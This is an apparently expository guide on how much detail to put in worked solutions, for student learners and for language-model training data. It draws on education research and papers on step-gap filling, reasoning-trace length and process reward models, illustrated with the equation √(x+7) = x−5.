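Evidence is mixed on prompts such as "Why does this step follow?", which a writer might use in place of written reasons to save work. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, lists results from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and others. Prompts had an average effect of 0.79 when students were studying text, 0.48 when solving problems and 0.36 when studying worked examples. Asking students to justify something had an effect of 0.42, about half the effect of asking them to conceptualise it (0.87).

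In Barbieri and colleagues' meta-analysis, worked examples with self-explanation prompts were less effective than those without. The comparison is between studies that may have differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence that prompts do harm. But Aditomo describes an experiment on probability in which university students given prompts did worse than students given the same examples without them. Aditomo also describes two studies in which asking for explanations made no difference.

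Cognitive load theory offers a plausible reason. Composing an explanation takes working memory, and a student who lacks the relevant principle has to search for it, which brings back the burden that the worked example was supposed to remove. A student who already understands the step gains little by writing the reason down. Prompts should therefore help most when a student knows the principle but hasn't yet connected it to the step. None of these averages directly tests that prediction.

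Having students explain to someone else is no safer. In Renkl's experiments, students who expected to teach the material learned no better and seemed to learn less, partly because of stress. When students explained examples to a partner, the listeners tended to do better than the explainers, although explainers with some tutoring experience did about as well. In another experiment, a partner asked "what if" questions, which are also useful for interviewing experts. The questions helped students with little interest in the material but seemed to hinder those who were already explaining well on their own.

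A writer can reasonably leave out a step that the intended reader can supply, but should write out any principle that is new to the reader. If the reader is supposed to do some of the work, a visible blank with the answer on the next page is better than an unmarked gap.

### Labelling what a group of steps achieves

A subgoal label is a short heading that names what a group of steps in a worked solution achieves. The square-root example has three subgoals:

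**Remove the root.** The root stands alone on the left, so square both sides.
x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25

**Find the candidates.** Collect the terms and factorise.
x² − 11x + 18 = 0
(x − 9)(x − 2) = 0
x = 9 or x = 2

Squaring can add false solutions, so we test the candidates in the original equation. When x = 9, √16 = 4 and 9 − 5 = 4, so 9 is a solution. When x = 2, √9 = 3 but 2 − 5 = −3, so we discard 2.

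The labels are meant to help when a problem changes. The equation x/(x−3) = 3/(x−3) has no square root to remove, but the student can clear the fractions instead and follow the same plan. The plan ends with rejecting the only candidate, 3. A student who remembers the example as "square, expand, factorise" has no obvious way to adapt it.

Richard Catrambone did much of the research on these labels. In his first study on the subject, with Keith Holyoak, college students learned about the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a given number of events in a fixed period. Everyone studied the same four examples, but only one group's had notes pointing out the subgoals. The test had two problems like the examples and four that required students to adapt the method. The groups did about equally well on everything except one of the four changed problems, where the students with notes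 did better.

That was a modest start, but Catrambone's later experiments consistently found that subgoals helped with changed problems. In one, he recorded what students said as they studied and found that labels improved their explanations. He argues that a label makes students treat some steps as a unit and ask why they belong together. As evidence, he found that having a label mattered more than its wording, and that setting the groups of steps on separate lines without labels worked just as well. Atkinson and colleagues find the evidence convincing. It would be stronger if more of it came from other laboratories. A later probability experiment also found that breaking examples into sub-problems improved learning, but Catrambone was a co-author.

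Layout alone can be enough to help students, so labels take almost no effort to add. They also help whoever checks the solutions. A writer can easily leave the test out of four lines of algebra, but a "Test the candidates" heading with nothing under it is hard to miss.

The expert may not think of the work in terms of subgoals, so the writer can start from the list of steps produced by the omission audit and group the steps by what they make possible. Squaring, expanding and checking that the root is alone all help remove the root. Collecting terms, factorising, looking for two numbers with sum 11 and product 18, and writing down both candidates belong to the second group, and the remaining three steps belong to the test. The writer then tries the headings on a changed problem. If the steps under one heading can change while the others stay the same, the division is probably in the right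 place. For √(x+7) = 4, squaring gives x + 7 = 16, so the second group shrinks to a single subtraction, but all three headings still apply.

Explanations should sit next to the lines they explain. In geometry, Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller found that worked examples lost their advantage when students had to look back and forth between a diagram and separate text. Putting the text into the diagram restored the advantage. A footnote explaining why 2 fails would create a similar problem in algebra, though probably a smaller one.

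### How many examples, and in what order

One worked example rarely shows which of its features matter. Stephen Reed and Cheri Ann Bolstad taught college students to solve problems about people working at different rates. Some students got a simple example, which put the numbers straight into an equation. Others got a complex one, in which some quantities had to be transformed first, and a third group got both. Other groups got a general set of procedures, alone or with one of the examples. The students who saw both examples did best, even compared with those who had one example and the procedures.

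For the square-root equation, a natural pair of this kind is √(x+7) = x−5, which is ready for squaring, and √(x+7) + 5 = x, which has to be rearranged first. Printing them together lets learners see the cue for squaring, a root alone on one side, and may teach it better than a paragraph about isolating roots.

Practice should follow each example closely. J. Gregory Trafton and Brian Reiser taught programming with six examples and six matching problems. Students who got each problem immediately after its example went on to solve new problems faster and more accurately than students who got all six examples first. So anyone commissioning solutions for students should ask for a matching unsolved problem with each one. Koedinger summarizes the research as showing that a mixture of examples and problems works better than either alone.

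### When detail gets in the way

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can stop helping, or do harm, as learners gain knowledge. Slava Kalyuga, who named the effect, and other cognitive load theorists explain it by redundancy. A reader who has a schema for quadratic equations can take in x² − 11x + 18 = 0 at a glance. If the solution includes three lines explaining how to factorise it, the reader still has to read them and match them with what they know, which uses working memory without teaching them anything.

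In experiments from 2006, Paul Ayres taught 13-year-olds to expand brackets in expressions such as 5(3x − 4) − 2(4x), using examples that presented the solution steps one at a time. Aditomo reports that these examples reduced errors in the first experiment. In the second, which looked separately at students with more and less prior knowledge, the examples increased errors for students who knew a lot and did not reduce them for students who knew little. The second experiment therefore shows that detail can do harm, but it doesn't show a complete reversal, because the same detail didn't also help beginners.

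Hellmann and Nückles, who had teachers predict students' success rates, redesigned their tasks for beginners by adding worked steps or guidance, or by improving the layout. The ninth-graders solved 51% of the redesigned tasks and 44% of the ordinary ones. For the trainee teachers, the reversal appeared in how hard the tasks felt. They rated the redesigned versions slightly harder, at an average of 2.33 on a six-point scale, against 2.11 for the ordinary versions. They also scored slightly lower on the redesigned versions, 76% against 79%, but that difference could easily be chance.

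That feeling could affect anyone who pays experts to review worked examples. A mathematician who finds a detailed solution tiresome may honestly report that it is badly written and cut the lines that beginners need. Experts should check whether a solution is correct, but students should decide whether it is too long.

### Removing the help step by step

If one student needs different amounts of help at different times, a single level of detail can't be right throughout a course. Fading deals with this by giving a complete worked example first and then removing steps, one at a time, from the examples that follow. A faded series for equations with square roots might run like this:

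1. √(x+7) = x−5, with all three parts worked out
2. √(x+3) = x−3, with the first two parts worked out and a blank under "Test the candidates"
3. √(x+13) = x−7, with only the first part worked out
4. √(x+8) + 4 = x, with no steps worked out

In the second example, the student is given the candidates 6 and 1 and has to reject 1. In the third, the student has to find the candidates 12 and 3 and then reject 3. In the last, the student has to notice that the root isn't alone, isolate it, and carry out the whole procedure, finding the candidates 8 and 1 and the answer 8. Because steps are removed from the end, the check is the first step the student does alone and the one they practice most.

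The evidence for fading comes largely from tutoring software. The version that saved time in *The worked-example effect* used faded examples. In the classroom studies that Koedinger describes, software that adapted the fading to each student improved long-term retention and performance on changed problems. A printed book can't adapt this way, but it can order the examples and let students start at the one that suits them.

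### Showing students a mistake

Correct examples show what to do, but a student may also need to see what goes wrong. An incorrect example for the square-root equation could follow the usual algebra to "x = 9 or x = 2" and then give both numbers as the answer.

Incorrect examples add little on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average effect was g = 0.136, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Barbieri and colleagues found that mathematics students gained more from correct examples alone than from incorrect examples, with or without correct ones alongside. These averages measure learning in general, and an incorrect example might still help students notice that kind of mistake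 without raising their scores much.

In the meta-analysis of incorrect examples, students learned more when the example came with an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it. The results for prompts are more encouraging here than for worked examples in general, perhaps because an error gives students something definite to explain.

The writer should probably also mark the error if the reader couldn't find it alone. The writer can ask a student who knows how to expand brackets to find the mistake in "x + 7 = x² − 25". The mistake in the answer "9 and 2" is harder to find because each line of algebra is correct, and a student who doesn't know about false solutions may accept it. For that student, the writer should mark the answer as wrong, show that 2 fails in the original equation, and explain why squaring introduced it. Unmarked mistakes of this kind are better kept for students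 who have already tested solutions correctly several times.

### Fitting the detail to the reader

The right amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows and, if the reader is a language model, possibly on which model it is. Two short questions are enough to choose a version of the square-root example for students. The students first solve x² − 11x + 18 = 0, then say whether x = 2 is a solution of √(x+7) = x−5, and why.

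A student who can't answer the first question needs the factorising written out, or a separate lesson on quadratics before meeting square roots. A student who solves the quadratic but accepts x = 2 needs only a line or two for the factorising and a full explanation of the test. A student who answers both correctly can skip to the last problem in the faded series. A writer who can produce only one version should write it for the second student and put the factorising on a separate page for those who need it.

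## Filling in missing steps before training a model

Developers train language models on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, many collected from exams, competitions and websites. Nobody can interview all the writers about the steps they left out. The alternative is to add the missing steps to the text, and Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *Mind the Gap*.

"Mind the Gap: Bridging Thought Leap for Improved Chain-of-Thought Tuning" represents a solution as a chain C = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ), where s₀ is the question, and assumes a completeness test V. V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is true when the move from sₖ to sₖ₊₁ is logically sound and detailed enough. If V is false for two adjacent steps, the solution has a "thought leap" between them. A repair inserts one or more steps there so that every adjacent pair in the new chain passes the test.

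In the four-line solution of √(x+7) = x−5, the last pair fails because (x−9)(x−2) = 0 doesn't lead directly to x = 9. Writing down both candidates and testing them closes the leap. Whether the move from the question to x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25 passes is less clear, because that depends on the reader, which V doesn't take into account. V also applies only to neighbouring steps. If a writer deletes a mistake along with its correction, the lines on either side still fit together, so there is no leap to find. Closing leaps can therefore restore omitted steps and some checks, but not false starts.

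### Learning from artificial gaps

Xu and colleagues created leaps themselves by deleting steps from solutions, so they didn't need an exact rule for V. They took the solutions from ScaleQuestMath, a large set of problems that small open models had generated, and split them into steps at the blank lines. They deleted one or two steps from solutions with at least six, or up to three from those with more than ten, and always kept the last step. They left about a fifth of the solutions intact so that the model would also learn to answer "No missing steps". They used the resulting 588,000 training examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, to locate each gap and write the missing text.

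On held-out solutions, the gap-filler had a precision (the share of its reported gaps that were real) of 78% and a "redundancy rate" of 1.6%. By the paper's formulas, these two numbers should add up to 100%. They would make sense if each intact solution counted as zero for both, in which case roughly 98% of the gaps the model reported were real.

Experts don't omit steps at random, and the steps they do omit may be harder to detect than randomly removed ones. The gap-filler can also learn to restore only the kinds of step found in the solutions it was trained on. When Xu and colleagues used it on real training sets, it mostly added calculations and opening plans. Only about 2% of the inserted steps were at the end of a solution, where results are verified and summarised. A buyer who wants more checking in a dataset can't assume that gap-filling will add it.

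### Deleting steps and restoring them

To find out whether leaps do harm, Xu and colleagues deleted steps from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 solutions to reworded school problems, and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, on the results. They tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. After 200 training updates it had these scores:

| Training solutions | Correct on GSM8K (%) |
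|---|---|
| Original | 67.63 |
| One step deleted | 62.77 |
| Two steps deleted | 60.35 |
| Three steps deleted | 39.80 |
| Final answer step only | 13.65 |

The difference between the first score and the fourth is the 27.83 points that the paper reports as the harm from severe leaps. The exact figure depends on when training stopped, because the three-step version was very unstable. The difference was 22 points after 110 updates and 41 after 190. Severe leaps clearly lowered the score, though, likely because a model trained to write "x = 9" straight after the squared equation has no text in which to work out the answer, so it mostly learns to guess.

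Solutions to grade-school problems are short, so losing three steps can remove most of the reasoning, and few experts omit that much. The repair experiment is closer to a buyer's situation because it starts with existing solutions as they are. Xu and colleagues ran the gap-filler on MetaMathQA and on NuminaMath, which has about 860,000 problems with solutions from exams, competitions and online forums. The gap-filler inserted nearly two steps per solution on average. They then fine-tuned two models on the original and repaired versions and averaged their scores on six mathematics tests. For comparison, they had a much larger general model, with 72 billion parameters, find and fill the gaps without special training.

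| Model and training set | Original (%) | Gain from gap-filler | Gain from 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | +1.35 | −1.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 43.87 | +5.87 | +4.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | +3.36 | +2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | +3.39 | +1.50 |

The gap-filler helped every time, but one small test inflates the average gains. AMC23 has only 40 problems but counts as much as each of the other five tests. Llama's score on it rose by 15.63 points, or about six problems, after the NuminaMath repair. Without AMC23, Llama's average gain falls from 5.87 to 3.9 points, and Qwen's average gain on the same data falls from 3.39 to about 1.6.

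Another experiment in the paper suggests how noisy these numbers are. Xu and colleagues removed the inserted steps from NuminaMath by position and retrained Qwen each time. Scores fell by 2.37 points without the opening steps, 3.41 without the middle ones and 3.04 without the final ones. These losses add up to 8.82 points, although all the insertions together had raised the score by only 3.39. It seems more likely that scores vary by a few points between training runs than that 31,000 closing steps, scattered over 860,000 solutions, account for nearly the whole benefit. The paper reports no repeated runs that would settle the question.

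### Closing gaps or adding text

A repaired solution has fewer leaps, but it is also longer and contains more text written by a language model, and either of these other changes could help by itself. To separate the effects, Xu and colleagues trained a second gap-filler that wrote a step wherever they told it to, and gave it random positions. On NuminaMath, random insertion raised Qwen's score by 0.64 points, compared with 3.39 when a gap-filling model chose the positions. On MetaMathQA, it raised Qwen's score by 1.82 points, compared with 3.36, and did not improve Llama's.

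Putting the steps in the right place therefore added between 1.4 and 2.8 points in these three comparisons. On some tests, though, random insertion did about as well. Llama trained on NuminaMath scored 26.15% on a set of olympiad problems with random insertions and 24.85% with targeted ones. The control is also slightly biased against extra text, because a model prompted to fill in a missing step will write one even where nothing is missing, and the result may be a clumsy repetition. Some of the difference may therefore come from bad insertions lowering the control's scores.

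A related experiment suggests that extra text accounts for more of the improvement. In *MathFimer*, which shares several authors with *Mind the Gap*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to restore single deleted steps but not to detect gaps. The model tries to insert a step between every pair of consecutive steps, and a filter drops any insertion that closely resembles the next line. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 3.8 points on average when they expanded MathInstruct, one of their training sets, in this way. A second and third round of insertions raised its GSM8K score further, from 75% to 80% and then 83%. Few gaps should have remained by the third round, so filling them probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

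Yan and colleagues also tested how much it matters who wrote the solutions. Llama scored 18.32% on the MATH test when trained on the original solutions from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Inserting steps raised this to 21.84%. Replacing the original solutions with ones written by a mathematics model raised it to 29.32%, and inserting steps into those raised it to 32.60%. Rewriting therefore raised the score by 11 points, while inserting steps added a little over 3 points to either set of solutions. The rewritten solutions may also have skipped fewer steps, so the 11-point gain may not be purely a matter of style. Still, a buyer who sees a large improvement after a model has repaired a dataset should ask how much of the original text was kept.

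Llama scored about 73% on GSM8K whether the model that wrote the insertions had 1.5, 7 or 72 billion parameters, so the benefit is unlikely to come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. These results suggest that inserting steps raises accuracy by a few points, and that placing them well accounts for perhaps half of that gain or more. None of the experiments compared targeted insertions with equally long, equally sensible text that filled no gap, so that share can't be estimated more exactly.

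### When less of the trace is enough

Hwang, Yun and colleagues seem to find the opposite in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). They took the long reasoning traces that strong models write before answering, often hundreds of steps, and cut out the middle of each, removing about 20% of the text overall. Models trained on the shortened traces did as well as models trained on complete ones, or slightly better. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged 75.19% on three tests when trained on shortened traces and 73.51% when trained on complete ones.

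Most of that improvement comes from one test of 30 competition problems, which the model attempted three times. The model got only four more answers right out of 90, so it is safer to conclude that the cut did no harm. Choosing steps at random lowered the average to 70.92%, and asking another model to shorten the traces lowered it to 60.08%.

Differences in what was cut explain much of the conflict with *Mind the Gap*. Every step in a four-line solution is needed, whereas the middle of a long trace contains attempts that the model later revises or drops. One large gap may also interfere with learning less than dozens of small ones, since the steps on each side of it still follow from one another. But cutting the middle also removes backtracking, which made up 14% of the steps there in one dataset, compared with 5% at the beginning. The three tests measured only final answers, so they can't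 show whether the trained models became worse at recovering from mistakes.

On the smaller dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that the cut helped only fairly capable models, those that scored above roughly 60 to 65 on tests of general knowledge. They compare weaker models to novices who need full guidance, and stronger ones to advanced learners who can fill in the rest.

### Matching the detail to the model

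Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested the effect of size more directly. They fine-tuned ten models on 7,500 problems, using either short solutions or long traces with a lot of reflection, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests. These are the results for the six Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters (billions) | Short solutions (%) | Long traces (%) |
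|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The four Llama models switched from doing better with short traces to doing better with long ones at a similar size, between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Size may partly be a proxy for knowledge, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Mixing long and short traces also worked well. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 45.9% when a fifth of its training examples were long.

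A person usually writes "wait" after noticing something, but a small model trained on long traces can learn to produce the word without that reason. Li and colleagues found that training on long traces mostly changed how readily a model used words such as "wait" and "but". *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long traces repeated itself in more than 60% of its wrong answers. In one answer, the model wrote "wait" 577 times and never reached a conclusion.

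This may fit the pattern in human learners, where beginners need more detail than experts, because "more detail" can mean either more of the necessary steps or more detours. A worked example for beginners includes every step and goes directly to the answer. A long trace is more like an expert's scrap paper, with detours that a weak reader can't tell from the steps that lead to the answer. Like beginners, small models may need solutions with small steps and few detours.

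Extra detail can hold back advanced human learners, but inserted steps did not hold back the larger model in the *MathFimer* experiments. Adding steps to three training sets raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's scores by 2.4, 3.8 and 0.3 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's by 2.6, 2.6 and 0.9. Buyers so far have little reason to leave missing steps out of a large model's training data, though they have some reason to avoid long exploratory traces when training a small one.

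### A fluent step that is false

The main danger in automatic repair is inserting a step that sounds plausible but is wrong. Suppose a gap-filler reaches the jump from (x−9)(x−2) = 0 to x = 9 and inserts "The expression under the root can't be negative, so we discard x = 2." The principle is true and the answer is right, but 2 + 7 = 9 isn't negative, so the principle doesn't rule out x = 2. A model that learns to discard the smaller candidate on these grounds will fail on √(x+7) = 5−x, where 2 is the solution.

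Gap-fillers see the later steps before they write, so they are prone to connecting two lines with a bad reason when they lack a good one. If the expert's next line is wrong, the inserted step may make it look justified and hide the gap that might have alerted a reviewer to the error. A program that compares final answers will miss these problems because the inserted step doesn't change the answer.

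Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some inserted steps are false. They used a second model to score the correctness of every insertion from 0 to 1. In NuminaMath, about 34,000 steps, or 2%, scored below 0.1, compared with 15% of the steps written by the untrained 72B model. Deleting the low-scoring steps didn't reliably improve the trained model's results, and the researchers conclude that the errors do little damage. That may be true of average accuracy, but it doesn't follow for error detection, because each false step left without comment is a training example in which an error goes unnoticed. The scoring model comes from the same Qwen family as the gap-filler and may make the same mistakes.

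People have checked very few of these steps. *MathFimer* reports that two of its authors reviewed 100 expanded solutions, with 94% agreement between the steps they judged correct and those the scoring model rated above 0.8. This supports the scoring model but doesn't measure how often the steps are wrong, and the reviewers were assessing their own method.

### Repairing a dataset before buying more

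A buyer can find out whether repair is worthwhile before paying for all of it:

1. Take a random sample of a few hundred solutions, covering every problem type and every writer.
2. Have two people mark the leaps independently. They need a description of what the reader already knows, and the list of steps from an omission audit if there is one. If they find few leaps, the money is better spent elsewhere.
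3. Repair the marked leaps with a gap-filler or a writer, and tag every inserted step so that it can be removed later. Leave complete solutions alone.
4. Have an expert confirm each inserted step with the later lines covered. The expert should ask whether the step is true and follows from what is already on the page, then uncover the next line and ask whether the step leads there.
5. Fine-tune a small model on the original version and on the repaired one, with the same settings and at least three runs of each. Add a third version with steps inserted at random positions.

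Covering the later lines in step 4 matters because a reviewer who knows the answer is 9 will accept almost any reason for rejecting 2. The expert shouldn't reject a step just because it seems obvious.

If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen insertions and finds none false, the buyer can claim with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is at most 1%. At that rate, 16,000 of the 1.6 million steps that the gap-filler added to NuminaMath would be false.

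The small model in step 5 should resemble the one the buyer intends to train, because the results above depend heavily on model size and prior knowledge. If the repaired version's advantage is smaller than the variation between runs, the test hasn't shown that the repair helps. If the random version does just as well, the buyer is paying for extra text and can probably get it for less. The test problems should include some like √(x+7) = 5−x, where a false reason that worked in training gives the wrong answer.

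## Dividing a solution into steps that can be checked

Process supervision judges the individual steps of a worked solution, not only the final answer, so it needs clear boundaries between steps and a verdict on each one. Developers usually collect verdicts on many solutions and train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict them. They then use this model's scores to pick the best of several attempts or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

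*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a process reward model by attaching each verdict to the token that ends the step, often a blank line, and ignoring the tokens in between. If the model gives a step probability r of being correct, the step adds −log r to the loss when it is correct and −log(1−r) when it is wrong, so giving 0.9 to a wrong step adds 2.3. If no boundary follows a step, the model has no separate verdict on that step to learn from.

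### From final answers to single steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among problems with a right answer, how often the reasoning contained at least one wrong step, which they called the trace error rate. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, and a model that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their trace error rates were much further apart, at 19.8% and 11.4%.

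To train a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. A major mistake was a step that contained false information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. When this reward model chose among 96 attempts by the imitating model, trace error fell to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions matched the human step labels better than the final-answer labels it had trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

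In 2023 Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI moved to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People labelled the steps of a model's solutions positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first error in each solution. A neutral step might be adding 5 to both sides of √(x+7) = x−5, which is valid but doesn't help. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels. A process reward model trained on it picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over final-answer supervision at about 8%. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that final-answer supervision rewards the verifier for approving flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

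Later researchers mostly changed the source of the verdicts. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes the shift from human labels to automatic ones, and then to models such as GenPRM, which generate written reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) scored solution steps without human labellers. They cut a solution off after a step and had a model, the "completer", finish it several times. The step's value is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, so if 6 of 8 succeed, the value is 0.75. A simpler "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. The method needs only a known final answer, and they used it to label about 440,000 solutions.

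The value measures the chance of success from that point on, not whether the step is true. Suppose a solution has correctly reached "x = 9 or x = 2". If the completer tends to report both numbers, all 8 continuations may fail, and the line scores 0. Now suppose 2 is rejected in a solution for the false reason that it makes the expression under the root negative. The continuations will almost certainly still give "x = 9", so the line scores 1.

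A completer that recovers from mistakes can also cause false steps to be marked as correct. After the false factoring (x−6)(x−3) = 0, a careful completer tests 6 and 3 in the original equation, finds that neither works, and factorises again. If 2 of 8 continuations recover this way, the false step gets a value of 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, but less accurate with more. This may be because a hard label marks a step correct if any continuation succeeds, so extra continuations give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. If it recovers one time in ten, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. But using only four makes it more likely that a correct but difficult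 step will be marked wrong. If the completer succeeds from such a step 30% of the time, all four continuations will fail 24% of the time, compared with 6% for all eight.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In the first, the reward model picked one of eight attempts at each problem, and its score was the percentage of picks with correct answers. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The score for this test, F1, combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors and has a maximum of 100.

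| Source of labels | Samples | Best of 8 (%) | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on PRM800K's human labels was the best at finding errors, although there were far fewer of these labels. The first test barely shows this difference because it counts only final answers and gives no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of the reward models. In the hardest set of problems, 259 solutions had a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on PRM800K found the error in 28% of them, compared with about 1% for the model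 trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

The human labels covered different solutions, so the fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where asking a language model directly whether each step was right worked better than using continuations. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which both methods located the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the solutions, and a model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. A buyer who can afford some human labelling could use it on the other 60%.

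### Three steps or seven

The number of steps affects both the cost of labels and what they reveal. Here is the square-root example, √(x+7) = x−5, divided in two ways:

| Three steps | Seven steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Square and collect terms: x² − 11x + 18 = 0 | 1. Square both sides: x + 7 = (x−5)² |
| | 2. Expand: x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25 |
| | 3. Collect terms: x² − 11x + 18 = 0 |
| 2. Factorise and read off the candidates: (x−9)(x−2) = 0, so x = 9 or x = 2 | 4. Factorise: (x−9)(x−2) = 0 |
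| | 5. Read off the candidates: x = 9 or x = 2 |
| 3. Test both in the original equation: only 9 works, so x = 9 | 6. Test both in the original equation: 9 works and 2 fails |
| | 7. Answer: x = 9 |

With 8 continuations per step, the first version needs 24 continuations and the second needs 56. For 5,000 solutions of this length, the totals are 120,000 and 280,000.

If both versions contain the false factoring (x−6)(x−3) = 0, the error falls in step 2 of the three-step version and step 4 of the seven-step version. Step 2 contains two operations, so labeling it wrong doesn't show which one failed. Step 4 contains only the factoring, so the same label identifies the error. An error in expanding (x−5)² would be even harder to locate in the three-step version, because step 1 covers three operations.

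In the longer version, step 5 now reads "x = 6 or x = 3", which follows correctly from step 4 but is false for the equation. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake incorrect, whereas Zhang and colleagues discarded those steps. Either rule works, but labellers need to know which one to follow, or some will mark step 5 right and others wrong.

Smaller steps need not require more continuations if the aim is only to find the first error. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, describe OmegaPRM, which uses continuations in a divide-and-conquer search. With the false factoring, the search might test the solution up to step 4 (bad), then step 2 (good), then step 3 (good), which would identify step 4 as the first error. That takes three tests and 24 continuations, the same as labelling the three-step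 version in full. The search can go wrong if a completer recovers after the error, because a stretch that contains the error will then look good.

### When the missing step is the problem

Deleting step 6, the test, from the correct seven-step version leaves six true lines and the right answer. A labeller who follows Uesato and colleagues' definition will find no false information and nothing to undo. Continuations from the last line will all end in 9. The labelling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025) calls a step good if it is correct, is easy to verify, fits the context and makes sensible progress, and "x = 9" meets all four criteria. A strict labeller might object that nothing justifies rejecting 2, but none of these rules requires that objection. A model rewarded for such labels can therefore earn the full reward without learning to check its candidate solutions.

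A separate verdict on the whole solution can catch missing steps. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses a model to score each step of a doctor's note and also the completeness of each problem in it. One note left out an MRI scan from the plan for a neck strain, and its completeness score was only 0.11. *BioPRM* (2026) similarly judges each step of a laboratory protocol and then the whole protocol. For a worked solution, the list from an omission audit can serve as the standard, with questions such as "Does the solution test the candidates in the original equation?"

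In algebra, a program can do some of this by solving every line and comparing the results. The original equation has one solution, 9. After squaring there are two, 9 and 2, and in the last line there is one again. The program can flag the last change as needing a reason. It would also catch the false factoring, which changes the solutions from 9 and 2 to 6 and 3. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts a verdict and can be fooled, from a program, which checks it. However, someone has to define the check for each kind of step, which is easy for equations but hard for a sentence that explains a choice.

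### Where to put the boundaries

*TRACES* (2026) surveyed definitions of a step and found that researchers haven't agreed on one. The most common method is to split a solution at line breaks, usually blank lines, because many language models already leave a blank line between thoughts. Human experts use blank lines less predictably. One expert may write four lines of algebra without a blank line, which this method would count as a single step, while another puts blank lines around every formula.

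Cutting at sentences is just as simple, but a step in mathematics often takes several sentences, and a column of equations may have none. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a cruder method, cutting after a fixed number of tokens and moving each cut to the next line break. This makes steps similar in length, which helps when comparing long traces, but it could easily put the factoring and the test in one step.

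*AdaptiveStep* (2025) divides a solution by the model's uncertainty, placing a boundary wherever the model gave the token it wrote a probability below some threshold. If the model is uncertain after the factoring whether to write "x = 9" or "Check", a boundary will probably fall there, which is a good place for one. But the boundaries depend on the model, and if it gave high probability to the mistaken factoring (x−6)(x−3), there will be no boundary at the mistake. Uncertainty can also produce too many steps. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried a related measure and found that the steps were far too short until it added a minimum length. It preferred to split at blank lines for its own method.

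The remaining approach is to divide the solution by logical unit. *StepWiser* (2025) gives a language model three rules for doing this: each chunk has one purpose, each line in it continues from the one before, and a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to verifying. For the square-root example, these rules would give something close to the three subgoals in the worked example for students: remove the root, find the candidates, and test them. The test gets its own verdict, which can then be used in a reward.

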